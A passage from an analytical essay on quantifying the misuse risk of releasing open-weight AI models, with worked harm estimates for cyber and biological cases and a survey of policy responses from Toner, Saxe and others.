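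Multiplying all the lowest values gives about $200,000, and multiplying all the highest gives $7.7 billion. Neither is a sensible bound, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a Monte Carlo simulation instead. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of results. If the ranges in the table are 90% ranges, independent and symmetrical in proportional terms, the added harm would fall between about $4 million and $400 million in 90% of draws. The assessment should report that range rather than "$40 million".

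The same paper suggests that the experts agree in advance how their estimates should change with indicators such as benchmark scores. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes having insurers estimate the harm per success. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter would have them do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would also be guessing, but they have experience estimating losses from events that have not happened yet.

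### Worked example: biological advice

Advice takes little computing. A gaming PC could answer a hundred hard questions, at 10,000 tokens each, in less than six days. Even a laptop streaming a large model from disk at 0.33 tokens per second could answer them in five weeks. More novices therefore have access to a model for advice than for building exploits, and this example puts their share at 20% instead of 2%. Laboratory work limits the number of attempts, so each actor gets one a year.

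The multiplier of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62) has some evidence behind it, from the randomised trial of novices. Applying it to a whole attack, to newer models and to people with more training is a large stretch. The $1 billion assigned to each success is the threshold for a major event in a paper discussed below. The other inputs are invented.

| | Novices | Small groups | State teams |
|---|---|---|---|
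| Actors with intent, per year | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Share with access, old assessment | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share with access, revised | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Success per attempt without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Multiplier from AI | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| **Added harm per year, old assessment** | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Added harm per year, revised** | $80,000 | $1 million | $0 |

The revised total is about $1.1 million a year more than without AI. At the two ends of the trial's range, it would be $700,000 less or $4.4 million more, so we can't tell from this evidence whether AI raises or lowers the total.

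This comparison uses the fixed baseline. If the baseline is GLM-5.2 instead, the added biological harm from GLM-5.3 may be close to zero, because Z.ai's further training concentrated on programming and hacking. This is a guess, because there is no good public comparison of the two models in biology.

The multiplier of 1 for state teams could also be too low. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged it could not rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If AI raised a state team's chance of success by 10%, that would add $5 million a year, several times as much as the novices and small groups together. This increase would not come from dropping the hardware assumption, because states already had the hardware.

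This result depends most on the harm per success. An attack that started a pandemic could cost thousands of times the $1 billion in the table, and no test of a language model reduces the uncertainty in that number. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, also finds biological terrorism the most uncertain case. It reports most of its conclusions as verbal ranges such as "likely or probable", which may be wiser than using dollar figures for biology. The arithmetic is still useful for identifying which assumption a conclusion depends on.

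### What common errors do to the result

The exploit example shows how much five common errors matter.

| Error | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Treating a download as a working capability | If every novice counts as having the full model, the harm they cause rises from $40,000 to $4.8 million |
| Treating the maker's recommended hardware as a minimum | If the groups needed the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, they would pay about $320,000 a month. If only 5% could afford that, the added harm falls from $40 million to $4 million |
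| Using last year's lag | A lag of 6 to 10 months puts a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, but GLM-5.3 came out in August |
| Counting model access as the only bottleneck | If every working exploit leads to damage, the criminal groups' added harm rises from $40 million to $400 million |
| Ignoring defenders' gains | The release looks harmful even if it makes attacks less successful overall |

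The last error can reverse the conclusion. In the example, attackers cause $648 million of harm a year with GLM-5.3 and $608 million without it. If defenders used the model to find and fix enough flaws to cut every attacker's success by just over 6%, the release would do no net harm. That figure is low because the invented harm from states is so large that a small percentage of it outweighs the harm criminals add by using the model.

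The assessment should also measure defenders' gains against a baseline. Many defenders could already use closed models at least as good as GLM-5.3, so only the extra flaws they fix because of the open weights should count. There may be few of these at a large bank and many at a small company. Software companies and well-run organisations get most of the benefit, while the new victims are mostly organisations that don't install patches.

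### Restrict, prepare or spread

People who accept roughly the same threat model still disagree about how to respond to it. Some want to limit releases. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach, in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. Under this approach, a developer might publish a model's weights in full, share them only with vetted partners, or keep them private.

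One developer's restriction can work only until another developer releases a comparable model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable model, 68 days after Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, the criminal groups in the example would have had to wait those 68 days, avoiding about $7 million of the $40 million. To avoid more, Moonshot would also have had to withhold its weights, as would the next developer with a comparable model. A tiered system therefore needs most of the leading developers to take part, including the Chinese ones.

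Open weights also have a benefit that the risk product leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, but accepts that they remove any chance of stopping criminals from using it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI poses misuse risks but warns that extraordinary controls are extremely burdensome. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Training a frontier model has a comparable physical bottleneck in the chips it requires, but running one no longer does.

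Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (spring 2025) builds a strategy on that difference. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier always takes enormous resources, while a fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. In her view, export controls can limit who trains frontier models but are useless against someone "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement."

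Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a closed model first shows an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and she wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying open releases somewhat, so she does support some restriction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case a year earlier, for adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

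The buffer has turned out to be too short for Toner's examples. She wrote that it often takes only a couple of years before a gaming chip can do what once took a world-class cluster. It now takes about a year, and less on larger machines. Nobody can retrain the staff of every water company in that time. She had warned that a buffer might be too short, that several threats might arrive at once, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking. Her strategy still works for defences that are quick to deploy, and it is also a reason to start the slow ones before anyone knows exactly which model will make them necessary.

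AISI also treats the lag as time to prepare, and cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders should get the strongest models as soon as possible, even if some attackers get them too. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more GPUs, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He also argues that restricting closed models mainly hurts defenders, because serious attackers already avoid those models to escape the developers' monitoring. He wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models as well. Otherwise, he argues, much of the world will let Chinese models run commands on its servers, which he considers a greater danger than misuse.

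Saxe argues, in part, that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, so AI gives it little. This fits the state teams in the example, whose added harm is zero, but it fits poorly for the criminal groups, which have the will to attack but lack the skill and account for nearly all the added harm. Saxe had also warned a little earlier that GLM-5.2 would let attackers work without being watched. His observation that there had been no crisis dates from 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the disclosures of "Black October".

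His argument is much stronger for closed models than for open ones. Giving thousands of defenders monitored access to a closed model helps them without giving criminals a private copy. Publishing the weights of a comparable model gives both sides the same tool, so an assessor would need evidence that defenders will use it first. Once anyone can download a model, access can no longer be restricted, and both Toner and Saxe would tell a hospital to fix its security weaknesses now.

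### Predictions that events could prove wrong

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich imagine that such an attack has happened and work back to the mistakes that could have allowed it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

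Casper described the paper's approach in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). A major event here is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Casper thinks two things about such an event are fairly easy to predict. The harm will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, which companies and government institutes already test for. The model will probably be either open-weight or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

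These predictions are useful for a threat model because they do not depend on the attacker's hardware. They could fail if terrorists caused that much harm in some other way, such as by using AI to plan an ordinary bombing, or if they used a closed model with good safeguards. The second test is weak because almost anyone would call the safeguards poor after a successful attack. Evaluators could make it fairer by rating each closed model's safeguards now. The prediction about open weights may also be hard to check because private use is difficult to trace.

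*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the areas most affected. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich in interviews that the group began using AI years ago, which supports part of this view. CSIS could be right about the trend and the Belfer paper about a rare, very large attack, since the two can coexist. An assessor who plans only for the large attack would miss most of what CSIS describes. The product can include both if the frequent small harms and the rare large one have separate rows, each with its own count of actors and attempts.
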